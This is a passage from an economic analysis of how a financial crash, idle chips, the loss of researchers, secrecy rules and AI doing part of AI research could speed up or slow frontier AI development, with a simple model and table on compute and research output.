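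OpenAI is more exposed to a fall in share prices because it has not yet sold shares to the public. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes the company as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than before, which reduces the value of earlier investors' and employees' shares. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, so it would soon need new money unless its revenue grew very quickly.

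The two kinds of laboratory are financially linked. Anthropic has promised $389.9 billion in compute spending to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. If it could not pay, those companies would have data centres without a tenant while their own cash flow was weak. When Commerzbank's customers cut back, German counties suffered in a similar way, including firms there that had never borrowed from the bank.

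A crash would probably move research towards whoever still had cash, as the banking collapse of the 1930s favoured large companies over independent inventors. Google would be the obvious winner among the frontier developers. Survivors could also buy or rent the failed companies' compute cheaply, but they would need to act quickly because the hardware would soon be outdated. If the performance a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, a dollar will buy about 11 times as much after six years, the working life Google assumes for its servers. The buildings and power connections would stay useful much longer.

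### Idle chips in a slump

A fall in demand without a financial crisis could speed up AI research for a while. The opportunity-cost theory applies better to chips than to people, because chips can switch easily between production and research. A data centre used to serve customers one day can run experiments the next, and a company that has already committed to paying for the compute saves little by leaving it idle.

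Redirecting compute from customers to research would bring Anthropic only a modest gain. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. If it lost every customer and all its revenue, and used the freed compute for research, its research compute would rise by only about a quarter. A company that uses a larger share of its compute to serve customers would have more to redirect.

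### Researchers and secrecy

AI research may be as sensitive to the loss of a few leading people as German mathematics was after 1933. Epoch AI describes how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to leading researchers and offered them enormous pay to join the company. For now, a researcher who falls out with one laboratory can usually join another in the same country, so the country loses little.

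A state programme that absorbed all the laboratories would remove that option, and researchers who objected would have to emigrate or give up frontier work. Those who emigrated would need compute on a scale that few countries have, and without it they would be like scientists who have lost their specialised equipment.

Secrecy orders would probably do less direct damage to frontier AI than they did to American inventors in the 1940s, because AI companies already keep much of their work secret. Epoch AI, for example, has little information about the compute behind closed models since early 2025. But security clearance rules could make it harder for people to change jobs, and knowledge often travels with people even when the papers are public. Secrecy could also keep new models from paying customers, as wartime orders kept Du Pont's inventions out of its catalogues.

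### When compute does the research

In every historical case, a shortage of materials and a loss of researchers were separate problems. The United States, for example, ran short of rubber in 1942 but still had its chemists. AI models now do part of the work of building new models, and they run on the same chips a company uses for its other computing, so losing compute also reduces its capacity for research.

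It is hard to say how much of the research AI already does, but the amount is rising fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Usage is an imperfect guide to results, since some of the agents' work may have little value. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, the core of its business plan, and Anthropic claims in it that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not get there.

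A simple model shows why the share matters. Suppose research depends equally on compute for experiments and on labour:

research = compute^0.5 × labour^0.5

Suppose also that AI can fully replace human labour, and that the amount of AI labour is proportional to compute. The weights are invented, and research starts at 100 in each row.

| AI's share of research labour | Research after compute halves | Research after compute rises fivefold |
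|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 | 224 |
| 25% | 66 | 316 |
| 75% | 56 | 447 |
| 100% | 50 | 500 |

Losing half the compute reduces research by 29 per cent if all the researchers are human, and by half if they are all AIs. Pooling compute also has a larger effect with AI researchers, because a government that gives a project five times the compute also gives it five times as many AI workers. During the Second World War, the Rad Lab had to recruit its 4,000 people from other work over several years. AI workers could start as soon as the chips were available, and would need no training beyond that of the model itself.

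If AI does most of the research, a one-time gain also becomes harder to distinguish from faster growth. Better methods let the same chips do more research, which may lead to still better methods. A single gain in compute could therefore keep widening a project's lead, and a single loss could put a country further behind each year. This depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If each improvement takes much more work than the last, the gap soon stops widening, and the effect is an ordinary one-time gain or loss.
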